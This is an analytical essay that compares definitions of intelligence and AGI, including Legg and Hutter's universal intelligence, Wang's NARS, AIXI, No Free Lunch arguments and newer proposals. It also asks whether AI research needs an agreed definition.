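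They used constructions of this kind to prove that every agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the top score on some reference machine. They also proved that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, scores close to the bottom on others. Hutter, who had helped invent both AIXI and the measure, concluded with Leike that scores on the measure are "entirely subjective".

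Excluding such a machine because nobody would seriously use it requires a way to tell which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find one have failed. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they can imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. We could accept only machines that need short translation programs to and from a trusted one, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine. This restriction might not help much anyway, since "do nothing" is a very short program and a machine that favours it need not be complicated.

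Researchers could agree on an ordinary machine, much as statisticians agree on a basket of goods to measure inflation. This would make scores comparable and probably remove most of the absurd rankings, but the ranking of close cases would still depend on which machine they chose.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula's weighting by simplicity. One reason for doubt is that Occam's razor is a rule about which explanation to believe, while the weights also determine how much each environment matters. A hospital takes many more bits to describe than a coin game, but most people would think it more important to do well in the hospital.

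### Efficient cross-domain optimization

*Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed a different graded definition. Yudkowsky thinks of an intelligent agent as one that steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. In another post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, he proposed measuring this by ranking all possible outcomes according to the agent's preferences and counting how many are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The smaller their share of the total, the greater the agent's "optimization power".

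For example, suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets its fourth favourite. Four of the 1,024 outcomes are at least that good, which is one in 256. The agent's optimization power is 8 bits, because halving the full range eight times leaves 1/256 of it.

Yudkowsky then divides optimization power by the resources the agent used. If one agent gets those eight bits from an hour of computing and another needs a year, they have the same optimization power but the first is more intelligent. "Cross-domain" means the agent must be able to do this in many kinds of situation, so Deep Blue, which can steer only a chessboard, has little intelligence in his sense. Like Albus, he wanted a definition that doesn't depend on human beings. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence* he dismissed the 53 definitions from dictionaries and psychologists in Legg's catalogue of 71 as "mere black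 boxes containing human parts".

MIRI adopted the idea as a working definition but admitted that it was imprecise. A more exact version would need standard sets of preferences and environments, which MIRI suggested weighting by human concerns. People care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about what it can do in the solar system than inside a black hole. This weighting avoids reference machines, but two people with different concerns could still rank the same systems differently.

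A reader on an online forum objected to using this definition alongside a separate one for general AI, which described systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. The reader argued that if intelligence already means optimizing across many domains, the definition of general AI more or less follows, and presenting the two as slightly different ideas would only confuse people.

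This view is partly right, because once breadth is part of intelligence, the word "general" in "general intelligence" seems redundant. But the definition of general AI adds a threshold, human performance, which a scale can't supply. It also leaves out resources. A machine that matched people at everything but used a city's electricity to do it would be an inefficient general AI, while a small program that could learn a little of everything with very few resources might be efficient across domains and still fall far short of people in all of them. A separate definition is therefore still useful, as long as its author says that it marks a point on the scale and leaves efficiency aside.

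### What No Free Lunch assumes

These scales all refer to a wide range of environments or domains, but some researchers think no system can be general over a very wide range. They cite the No Free Lunch theorems, mathematical results associated with the computer scientist David Wolpert. The popular version is that no learning method works best on every problem.

A quiz with three yes-or-no questions shows how the theorems work. It has eight possible answer keys. Suppose a student learns that the first two answers are both "yes". Two keys are left, one with "yes" for the third question and one with "no". If all eight keys were equally likely to begin with, the first two answers don't help the student guess the third, and any method has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right.

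Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general case by the same kind of counting. If a rule assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m inputs, then k^(n−m) rules fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those rules give each possible output, so every output has a probability of 1/k. Their example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit this evidence. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, which is true under only one in 19 of those rules.

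The theorem depends on the assumption that every rule is equally likely, and nearly all of those rules have no pattern. In a world governed by such a rule, a child who had burned a hand on nine hot stoves would have no reason to expect the tenth to hurt. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that people often use the theorem to argue that general-purpose algorithms can't exist and that researchers should stick to particular domains. That argument works only if real problems come from this uniform distribution.

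A specialist would do just as badly there. Training a chess program on a million positions would not help it evaluate the next one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer specialists to generalists. That preference requires the further assumption that there are patterns within chess, or within medicine, but hardly any shared between them.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues instead that the problems people care about share a lot of structure that suits neural networks well. The success of neural networks with images, speech and text is decent evidence for this claim, but it isn't logical proof. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if every sequence of problems is equally likely, past problems reveal nothing about future ones. They illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures that each follow a random rule and die if it gives a wrong answer.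 After three days the survivors have answered three questions correctly, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance.

Every learner must therefore begin with some bias that it didn't get from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues favour short programs, as Legg and Hutter did, but they accept that "short" depends on the language. They measure length relative to everything the learner already has access to. The text of *Hamlet* takes thousands of words to write out, but you can point someone who owns a copy to it in three. This makes simplicity explicitly relative to what a learner knows, so it is a reasonable guide to prediction but not a neutral scale for ranking all possible agents.

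### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) use No Free Lunch to argue that AI researchers should give up generality as a goal. They say a definition of the field's goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and find that each popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these requirements. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment.

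This objection doesn't seem to apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, which doesn't require an agent to do well everywhere. The formula gives every agent a score, including bad ones, and it weights environments unequally, whereas No Free Lunch assumes that all problems are equally likely.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from energy. A system that divides a fixed supply of energy among more tasks has less for each. This argument is separate from No Free Lunch, though they treat it as a restatement, and it is a better one because real energy budgets are always finite. But it assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, whereas learning to read helps a person with law, cookery and chess openings. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, and add that it can do harm when they compete for the same capacity.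 Researchers have to find out by experiment how these effects balance, and the answer may well differ between folding proteins and folding laundry, the contrast Goldfeder and colleagues use.

They also deny that human beings are general. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. This confuses level of skill with breadth. Losing to a program shows that Carlsen is less skilled at chess, but he can also hold a conversation and drive a car. Their echolocation example is stronger, because echolocation is a whole kind of task that some animals do well and people don't.

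Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis thinks a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough, and that with real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but most of the others are like the patternless quizzes, and no one has any use for a machine that can solve them. Their reply doesn't show that people are narrow across the problems that come up in practice.

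They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This is remarkably broad for a proposal that rejects generality. The main change is that an SAI needs to be able to learn each task, but doesn't have to be able to do them all already. Wang and Goertzel's description of AGI as the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience" already came close to this.

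The definition of "useful" affects the measurement of learning speed, though Goldfeder and colleagues leave the word undefined and say that the choice of definition makes little difference to their argument. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and nursing in a year, while another takes a month to learn each. To say which learns faster overall, someone has to decide how much chess and nursing count, so the problem of weights arises here too.

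### A stage between narrow and general

If narrow and general AI are too far apart to be useful categories, one could add a stage between them. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) does this with a definition based on hyperparameters, the settings people choose before or during training, such as how fast a network learns or how many layers it has. A system has adaptive intelligence to the extent that it needs no such settings from people and still performs competitively on a diverse range of tasks. Narrow systems need many settings, automated systems tune some but add new ones, adaptive systems need none, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk says that no system has reached zero such settings yet.

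This proposal is appealing because people can count settings, but they have to agree on what counts as a setting, and Kriuk includes even the choice of a prompt template. An engineer could also lower the count by fixing every setting before release, which would make the system less adjustable without making it more adaptive. To prevent this, the definition requires good performance on diverse tasks, so it still relies on an unstated idea of which tasks are diverse.

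The count also measures dependence on engineers, which isn't the same as narrowness. A program that taught itself chess without any settings from people would still only play chess. Kriuk's measure could be useful for reducing the work of tuning models, but it isn't much help in judging how much a system can do.

### General for which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the dependence on tasks explicit. In this framework, the claim that a system is an AGI is incomplete unless it specifies a family of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The claim that a watch is waterproof is similarly incomplete without a depth.

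His proof that generality is relative uses a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system can meet the requirements if only the first task ever comes up, but it fails if only the second does. The proof is valid, but it depends on allowing a "range" of tasks that contains just one. A chess engine would pass the framework's test of breadth in a world where chess was the only task, though hardly anyone would call it broad. It might still fail other requirements, such as improving through experience. The proof shows that people need to name the tasks, but not that all ways of choosing them are equally good.

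Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being general, but his theorem proves less than this. The claim holds only for a system that already fails as often as the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system currently fails on none. That system would no longer qualify if 6 per cent of its work became a task it can't do, but it would still qualify if only 1 per cent did.

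One could try to avoid the problem by requiring good performance under every possible mix of tasks. Majumdar shows that this is equivalent to judging a system by its worst task. In the three-environment example, this separates the generalist, which gets 0.5, from both specialists, which get 0, without any need for weights. But if someone adds a task that no system can do, every system gets 0 and the scale is useless.

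Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and reject a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a broader range of goals and environments. This resembles Legg and Hutter's view, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no non-arbitrary way to list all those goals and environments, let alone weigh them against one another. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another about equally plausible model will give it a very different number.

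They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. A strange error on one task is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, and a high IQ score is weak evidence that it is generally intelligent. Psychologists can learn something about a person's other abilities from an IQ test because those abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not go together in the same way in a machine.

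Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that there is no sharp break between narrow and general AI, and they want to drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. This seems too strong, because they also say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. If nearly every measure gives the same ranking, it doesn't matter much that the choice of measure is arbitrary.

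The arithmetic of the three environments supports this. An agent that does at least as well as another at everything, and better at something, scores higher under any positive weights. A specialist that scores 1 on one task and 0 on the rest beats an agent that scores 0.5 on every task only if its one task has more weight than all the others combined. To rank Deep Blue above an ordinary adult, someone would have to give chess more weight than nearly everything else people do. Leike and Hutter's rigged machine did something like this when it gave one environment a weight of 0.999.

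The word "general" is therefore clear enough to separate a chess program from a person, but much less clear when comparing two broad systems with different strengths. Suppose one is brilliant at mathematics and law but can't reliably tidy a kitchen, and the other is decent at all three. A university and a care home could reasonably disagree about which is more generally capable, and more precise measurements wouldn't settle the disagreement.

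## Can a definition guide the building of an AI system?

A university or a care home can choose between two finished systems by trying both, but an engineer has to decide what to aim for before anything is built. Wang thinks a working definition matters at this stage. It sets the project's objective and determines which features of the human mind the designers need to reproduce. A team that wants a machine to pass for a person in conversation has to copy human slowness and mistakes in arithmetic, while a team that wants a good maths tutor can leave them out.

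Wang also warns that a project can fail if its design decisions rest on different definitions. Suppose half of a team wants the machine to pass for human and the other half wants it to be good at maths. The first group will add delays and mistakes that the second is trying to remove, and better engineering won't resolve this conflict.

### Five ways to resemble a mind

Wang describes any agent, human or computer, by three sequences over time: its percepts (P), its internal states (S), and its actions (A). With H for a human and C for a computer, each definition of intelligence becomes a claim about how C should resemble H. Wang finds five common versions of this claim. In the table, capital letters stand for whole sequences, and lowercase letters for a single percept (a problem) or a single action (a solution).

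| Perspective | What has to be similar | In symbols | Kind of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and outputs | P(C) ≈ P(H), S(C) ≈ S(H), A(C) ≈ A(H) | A simulation of the brain, such as the Blue Brain project |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs | P(C) ≈ P(H), A(C) ≈ A(H) | A chatbot built to pass Turing's imitation game |
| Capability | The solution to a given problem | p(C) ≈ p(H), a(C) ≈ a(H) | A chess machine |
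| Function | The way a problem leads to a solution | a = f(p) for each, with f(C) ≈ f(H) | A program for planning or for vision |
| Principle | The way a lifetime of experience leads to behaviour | A = F(P) for each, with F(C) ≈ F(H) | Wang's NARS, or Hutter's AIXI |

A program of the form f takes one problem at a time and doesn't use its history, so the same problem always gets the same answer. F takes in everything the agent has perceived, so the same question can get a different answer after a year's experience. Wang puts artificial neural networks outside the structure perspective because their designers take ideas from the brain but don't judge the result by how closely it resembles one.

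Wang concludes that the five perspectives define separate research fields, which share the name "AI" for historical reasons. He disagrees both with researchers who think the perspectives will all lead to the same result and with those who think each describes one part of intelligence and someone will eventually put the parts together. He compares intelligence to Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, which looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. The range and the cliff are views of the mountain, so nobody could assemble the mountain from them.

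The structure and behaviour conditions seem more closely connected in Wang's own symbols, where any computer that meets the first also meets the second, because the first includes the second. Wang says that an accurate simulation of a brain wouldn't necessarily behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a human body and human experience. But a simulation without these would lack human percepts, so it wouldn't fully meet the structure condition. Real projects still diverge because they take shortcuts. An engineer who cares only about capability will discard every detail of the brain that doesn't improve the machine's chess, including details that a neuroscientist has to keep.

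### How Wang's definition leads to NARS

Wang has worked for more than three decades on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, and he uses it to show how a definition can shape a design. He defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. For example, a delivery robot would have to work under those conditions in a town it has never seen.

If knowledge is insufficient, nobody has given the robot a procedure for many of the problems it will meet. Writing one procedure for blocked roads and another for locked gates, as an ordinary programmer would, requires knowing the problems in advance. A computer can only follow procedures, so Wang makes them very small. Each is a rule of inference, such as "if A is B and B is C, then A is C." The rules apply to any subject, and the system combines them as each problem requires. When the robot meets a blocked road, it draws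 on what it believes about bridges, traffic and the time of day. Someone could write down the steps afterwards as an algorithm, but the robot might never follow the same steps again, because its beliefs will have changed.

Insufficient knowledge also changes what "true" can mean. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) starts with an idealised logic, in which a system has a finite set of statements, K, and adds everything that follows from them to get a larger set, K*. A statement is true if it belongs to K* and false if it doesn't. Suppose K contains "robins are birds" and "birds are animals". Then "robins are animals" is true, but "robins eat worms" is false because nothing in K implies it. This makes sense only if K already contains everything relevant. A system that keeps learning can't assume that, so NARS treats every belief as open to revision and replaces true and false with degrees of support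 from the evidence so far.

The logic uses two numbers for this. If w is the amount of evidence about a statement and w⁺ is the part that supports it, then:

- frequency = w⁺ / w
- confidence = w / (w + k), where k is a constant, usually 1

Suppose the robot has met four dogs and three were friendly. Its belief that dogs are friendly has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. After forty dogs, thirty of them friendly, the frequency is still 0.75 but the confidence has risen to about 0.98. The confidence can never reach 1, because the next dog might always be different. A single probability would be 0.75 in both cases, so it wouldn't show how much evidence the robot has.

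Wang insists that these numbers are not probabilities. Using two numbers doesn't establish this, because a statistician can also track the amount of evidence, with a spread of possible values that narrows as they observe more dogs. His better reason is that probability theory requires a system's beliefs to be consistent with one another. A system short of time can't check every belief against every other, so NARS has to tolerate contradictions and reduce them by revising its beliefs as it goes.

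Shortage of time affects the rest of the design. New tasks arrive while the robot is still working on old ones, and it could keep drawing conclusions from any of them indefinitely. NARS therefore gives each task a priority based on experience and divides processing time accordingly. A dog running towards the robot gets more processing time than planning tomorrow's route. NARS also forgets things to save time and memory. Wang points out that he didn't have to program attention and forgetting as separate mental functions, since both follow from the way the system manages its resources. The robot may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, because it happened to use different beliefs each time.

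Rapaport doubts the first step, that a system short of time and knowledge can't rely on a fixed procedure for each problem. AI researchers have used heuristics from the beginning, and he defines a heuristic as an exact algorithm for a slightly different problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. For example, a satnav that has no time to find the shortest route can run a fixed algorithm that finds a fairly short one. This handles a shortage of time without anything like NARS, but it helps less with a shortage of knowledge, because someone has to know beforehand which substitute problem will do. Wang makes a related complaint about Herbert Simon's programs, which used heuristics but didn't learn or revise them. So the need to accept unfamiliar tasks is probably a stronger reason to build something like NARS than the shortage of time is.

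Even so, the design doesn't follow logically from the definition, and Wang accepts that other systems might satisfy the same definition. Thórisson, who agrees with most of it, had already helped to develop a different architecture called AERA, which writes its own programs. In *What the F∗ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) says that AERA emphasises analogy and causality. Small changes to the definition can also change the direction of research. Crosby and Shevlin say that their amendment, which gives success at tasks a larger role, would bring Wang's research programme closer to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error from rewards.

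### AIXI and unlimited computation

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of an agent's rewards over all computable environments, leads to a very different design. If intelligence is a score, the obvious thing to want is the agent with the highest possible score. That agent is AIXI, and it chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every program that could have produced all its observations so far.
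2. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
3. For every possible plan, it works out the total future reward under each program and takes the weighted average.
4. It carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

Suppose AIXI has one action left, pulling either the left or the right lever, and only two programs fit its observations, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, while the right lever gives 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one. The right lever's expected reward is 8/9, so AIXI pulls it.

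In reality, infinitely many programs fit any set of observations, and no computer can carry out AIXI's calculation. Looking ahead is hard even with a single known program. If an agent has ten possible actions each turn and the environment has ten possible responses, there are 100 combinations per turn and 10²⁰ sequences over ten turns. AIXI examines all of them, whereas NARS would follow up a few that seemed promising, at the risk of missing the best one.

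Wang classifies both AIXI and NARS under the principle perspective, so the choice of perspective does not determine most of a system's design. Much of the difference between these two designs comes from a further assumption about resources.

Wang also objects that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This seems unfair, because the environment's response can depend on everything the agent has done. An agent that climbs a playground slide now can be rewarded for sliding down it next turn. The program that governs the environment stays fixed, much as the laws of physics stay fixed while people build houses. Wang's argument that an agent needs generalisation and abstraction is stronger. A robot crossing a road needs the concept of a car but does not need an exact description of every atom in one.

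### Do resource limits belong in the definition?

Legg and Hutter argue that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence, as Wang does, is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they never ran short of time. Legg and Hutter add that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't seem more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency an important goal for AI research, but separate from intelligence.

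Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, even if nobody states it. He also objects that AIXI basically works by trying every possibility, which people don't usually call intelligent.

He has a good answer to the charge that the condition is superfluous, though he gives it while discussing psychology. A definition mentions only what distinguishes the things its users want to compare. Psychologists compare people with one another, and since everyone runs short of time and knowledge, they have no reason to mention it. Researchers who compare people with computers and theoretical models can't take this shortage for granted, and AIXI shows what happens when they leave the condition out. Thórisson also supports the condition, arguing that scarcity forces an agent to be general because the physical world constantly presents new situations and thinking about them takes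 time and energy.

Hammer and Lofthouse, who develop a version of NARS, report in *State of AI at the dawn of 2021* (2021) that Wang's definition won the most agreement in a survey with 567 participants, but that some participants objected to the resource condition and to the need to adapt in real time. Hammer and Lofthouse think some of the objections arise because many AI systems, unlike animals, don't have to adapt after release.

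Legg and Hutter seem to have the better argument when the task is to judge a finished machine. A machine with unlimited computing power that could master any environment would fail Wang's condition that resources be finite, yet hardly anyone would accept that it had no intelligence. Wang has the better argument when the task is to design a machine, because ignoring resource limits leads to an agent that nobody can build. Anyone who wants a working version must first work out how to use fewer resources.

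### Thórisson's searchlight

Researchers have to define intelligence before they understand it, so their first definitions will probably be poor. Thórisson accepts this and compares a working definition to a searchlight, because it is meant to draw attention to the key features of something poorly understood. Researchers should improve the definition as soon as they learn more.

Thórisson warns that leaving a key feature out of a definition can lead researchers to study something else without noticing. His clearest example comes from developmental psychology. Suppose researchers defined cognitive development as the difference between one person's abilities at two points in time. They would test children at four and again at six and compare the scores, which is easy to do. But this would draw them away from the process they wanted to understand, by which a mind grows through contact with its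 surroundings, and their results might not apply to it.

Something like this happened to the word "learning" in AI. Wang says that machine-learning researchers now usually mean a process in which one algorithm takes in data and produces a model, which then performs the task. Hammer and Lofthouse compare this to evolution, which gives a firefly the ability to detect and catch its prey without having to learn how. Similarly, engineers optimise a system before release, and it may learn nothing afterwards.

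But this narrower definition has been very productive. Hammer and Lofthouse credit the approach with success in computer vision, translation and games, and Wang himself calls the definition exact, simple and fruitful. A definition can therefore be very useful even when it changes what researchers study. Thórisson's warning still applies to anyone who treats results about optimisation before release as results about how animals or people learn.

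Rapaport shows that a definition can give direction without leading to any particular design. He distinguishes forward-looking definitions, which suggest what researchers should work on, from backward-looking ones. His main example of a forward-looking definition is the conjecture in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name. John McCarthy and his co-authors proposed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

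Rapaport defines AI as "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition is computable. Cognition here includes perception, language, emotion, planning and much else. One team can work on language and another on planning without either accepting a theory like Wang's. Wang fears that this approach produces fragments that nobody can fit together. Rapaport answers that separate modules with a central coordinator might work, and that fragmentation hasn't seriously held back mathematics or physics. His definition gives researchers a common question, but Wang's gives a team more help in deciding what to build next.

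### Did language models need a definition?

Large language models are a hard case for anyone who thinks research needs a definition to guide it. Their developers first trained neural networks to predict the next piece of text. In Wang's description of ChatGPT, human trainers then rewarded or punished the model's replies. The developers also made the models much larger. According to Bennett, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) and was trained on 45 terabytes of text. He attributes the growth mainly to better hardware, which engineers had first developed for computer games.

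None of this required anyone to define intelligence. Engineers could measure how badly a model predicted text, change something and see whether the error went down. By 2025, according to Bennett, this kind of large-scale approximation dominated the field. So a definition of intelligence isn't necessary for progress, even progress towards systems with very broad abilities. Stone argued in 2020 that the field benefits from projects that aren't tied to any working definition, and language models are good evidence for his view.

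A definition can also lead a careful researcher to underrate an approach that works. In 2023, Wang denied that language models were intelligent and expected them to be of little use for problems beyond what people already agreed on. Later models have proved that forecast wrong. His classification could still be right under his own definition, but it was a poor guide to what the technology would achieve.

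Wang replies that anyone who claims to be doing AI has a working definition, stated or not, and reveals it through their choice of goals, methods and tests. In his 2023 article he linked ChatGPT to the behaviour perspective, according to which an AI should act like a human being.

This fits the first stage of training quite well, because a model that predicts human text gets better by writing more as people do. It fits the later stages less well, because trainers who reward helpful replies want something other than average human behaviour. In a 2025 talk, Wang mentioned that developers had since added step-by-step reasoning, reinforcement learning and search. These seem intended to produce correct answers, a goal that belongs to the capability perspective. If the developers had an implicit definition, it apparently changed along the way or combined two perspectives. Wang expects conflicting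 objectives to damage a project unless one is clearly primary, but this mixture doesn't seem to have done much harm.

The same talk quotes the slogan "Next-token prediction is enough for AGI". This is a claim about how to reach AGI and doesn't define it, so two people could accept the slogan and still disagree about whether a given model had reached AGI.

If every goal counts as an implicit definition of intelligence, every project has one, and nothing in the history of AI could count against Wang's claim. To test the claim, a historian would have to find decisions that are better explained by developers' views of intelligence than by the aim of lowering prediction error or meeting user demand. Developers may have made such decisions, but the success of language models doesn't settle whether they did.

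### What NARS and AIXI had produced by 2026

Work on NARS has produced a detailed logic, several working programs and some small demonstrations. In 2021, Hammer and Lofthouse described a robot that had to find a bottle and pick it up while learning to explore and avoid obstacles. The robot used OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a practical version of NARS, to reason and learn as it went, and it recognised objects with YOLOv4, a neural network trained beforehand. The demonstration shows that NARS can control a real machine while learning, and that Wang's design benefited from a component that came out of the narrower idea of learning.

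More recent work connects NARS to language models. *PCRLLM* (2025) uses NARS's logic to constrain each step of a language model's reasoning. The logic is also suited to combining answers from several models, because models seldom give a statement exactly the same degree of support and NARS's rules can merge conflicting judgements. Wang's 2025 talk listed language models among the tools his group was using.

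*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark for translating ordinary language into Narsese, the formal language that NARS uses. The benchmark includes only problems whose translations produced the known answer when run in ONA, so it can't show how often ONA gets such problems wrong.

NARS also remains a system for specialists. *DriftScript* (2026) introduces a programming language for it, partly because Narsese is so hard to read and write that it discourages people from experimenting. The theory is also still changing. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (July 2026) identifies a paradox in how the logic handles goals and proposes an extension to deal with it.

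These results are modest compared with those of language models, but the comparison isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because companies have put far more money, hardware and people into language models. The record of NARS shows that a definition can keep a research programme coherent for decades, but not that the programme will lead to general intelligence.

AIXI has mainly led to theory, including the proofs about reference machines and Hutter's continuing work on induction. Bennett notes that working approximations exist. One from 2011, by Joel Veness, Hutter and others, learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. Because the definition leaves out resource limits, they had to restrict the kinds of environment the program considered, and have it sample possible futures instead of examining them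 all, to make it run on an ordinary computer.

Bennett's own work offers a more direct test of whether a definition can improve a design. He defines intelligence as adaptability, and judges software, hardware and environment together. This leads him to reject AIXI's preference for the shortest explanation in favour of the one that imposes the weakest constraints while still meeting the requirements. A cook who learns "stir until smooth" has a weaker rule than one who learns "stir clockwise for four minutes with a wooden spoon", and can still follow it without a wooden spoon. In experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rule improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing the shortest. Binary arithmetic is a very small domain, so the advantage might disappear in larger ones, but researchers can test this by running the same comparison there.

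## Does the field need an agreed definition?

A team can choose a definition, build something, and see whether the choice helped. A whole field is harder to organise, because its members have to understand and use one another's results. Some researchers think they can't do this well until they agree on what "intelligence" means. Others think agreement would do more harm than good.

### Wang's case for converging

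People who mean different things by "AI" are unlikely to agree on how to test it. Wang considers this a serious problem because a research community needs shared benchmarks and milestones to tell whether it is making progress. He also thinks groups with different goals find it hard to cooperate. Governments now make policy on AI, and without a clear definition they will struggle to judge what AI systems will soon be able to do. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, similarly think that research across disciplines would benefit from a common understanding of intelligence and sound ways to measure it.

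Wang accepts that a science normally has competing schools, but he complains that AI researchers, unlike those in other sciences, don't even agree on which problems to study. Two presidents of the AAAI, a leading scientific society for AI, took opposite views of this variety. Randall Davis welcomed it in his 1996 address and described AI as the study of "the design space of intelligences". Ronald Brachman worried in 2005 that the field was fragmenting, and urged researchers to think about how components work together in a whole system.

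Still, Wang says the field can't stop work until everyone accepts a definition, and that theoretical argument alone won't produce a consensus. The boundaries of physics, chemistry and biology also formed gradually. In the meantime, he asks only that researchers recognise that their goals differ and say which one they have in mind. He thinks the different kinds of research may eventually get separate names, probably once one definition has shown "undeniable success".

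Meeting this smaller request would achieve much of what Wang wants from convergence. To cooperate, each team needs to know what the other is trying to build, but they don't need the same goal. The bottle-fetching robot that Hammer and Lofthouse described combined NARS with a neural network that came from a different idea of learning. Teams can also share a benchmark without sharing a definition. If one team thinks translation requires intelligence and another thinks it doesn't, they can still compare scores on the same translation test and disagree only about whether the higher-scoring system is more intelligent.

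### Stone's case for several definitions

Stone complains that Wang says there is room for different definitions but keeps arguing for a single one. On Wang's own view, each definition picks out some features of human intelligence to reproduce and drops others. Stone argues that a field that wants to investigate many features therefore needs many definitions. People already distinguish spatial from emotional intelligence, and teams studying each will build quite different things. Stone adds that the best definitions to work with will change as knowledge and tools improve.

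Stone also warns that narrow definitions can exclude good work. One of Wang's five perspectives defines AI by its ability to solve the problems people solve, and Stone thinks Wang's description of it seems to stop at human performance. Taken literally, that description would exclude the game-playing programs that beat every human.

The history of neural networks gives Stone some support. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) recall in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field neglected deep learning for decades, partly because gatekeepers were hostile to unpopular approaches. Meanwhile, industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists supply. The field sidelined neural networks without an official definition of intelligence, so having several definitions might not have prevented this. But an official definition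 that favoured explicit rules would have given the gatekeepers another argument against neural networks.

On policy, Stone and Wang are closer than they seem. Stone wants governments to regulate sector by sector, while Wang wants one set of rules for systems whose behaviour is fixed by their design and another for systems that get most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, from experience after they start running. Suppose a hospital has one program that always reads X-rays the same way and another that changes its methods as it sees more patients. A regulator could test the first program once but would have to keep checking the second. Regulators would need this distinction whether they were writing rules only for hospitals or for all AI. They would have to define "learns after release", which is much easier than defining intelligence.

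### Muehlhauser's case for imprecision

In *What is Intelligence?*, written for MIRI in 2013, Luke Muehlhauser gave another reason not to wait for an agreed definition. Some AI experts had refused to say when human-level AI would arrive because nobody had defined the term properly. Muehlhauser agreed that precise definitions matter, but thought they usually come late in research.

One of his examples, taken from the physicist Milan Ćirković, is the concept of number. Mathematicians gave it its modern definition only in the twentieth century, after developing axiomatic set theory. Because the square root of −1 shortened their work and gave correct results, they also used it for about two hundred years before they could explain what it meant.

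His main example is the self-driving car, an idea that people have described in various vague ways since the 1930s. It isn't obvious which vehicles should count:

- a car guided by a cable buried in the road
- a modified 1955 Studebaker that could brake for obstacles by itself, but could steer only through turns that someone had programmed beforehand
- the Navlab car that crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself for 98.2 per cent of the trip
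- the robotic cars that finished a 132-mile off-road course in 2005, with only the GPS coordinates of the route to guide them
- Google's car, which by 2013 had driven itself more than 500,000 miles without an accident but still had trouble with snow and difficult merges

Engineers made steady progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on a precise definition of the term. Muehlhauser was glad that nobody had waited for one before discussing the cars seriously, and he thought people should treat AGI the same way.

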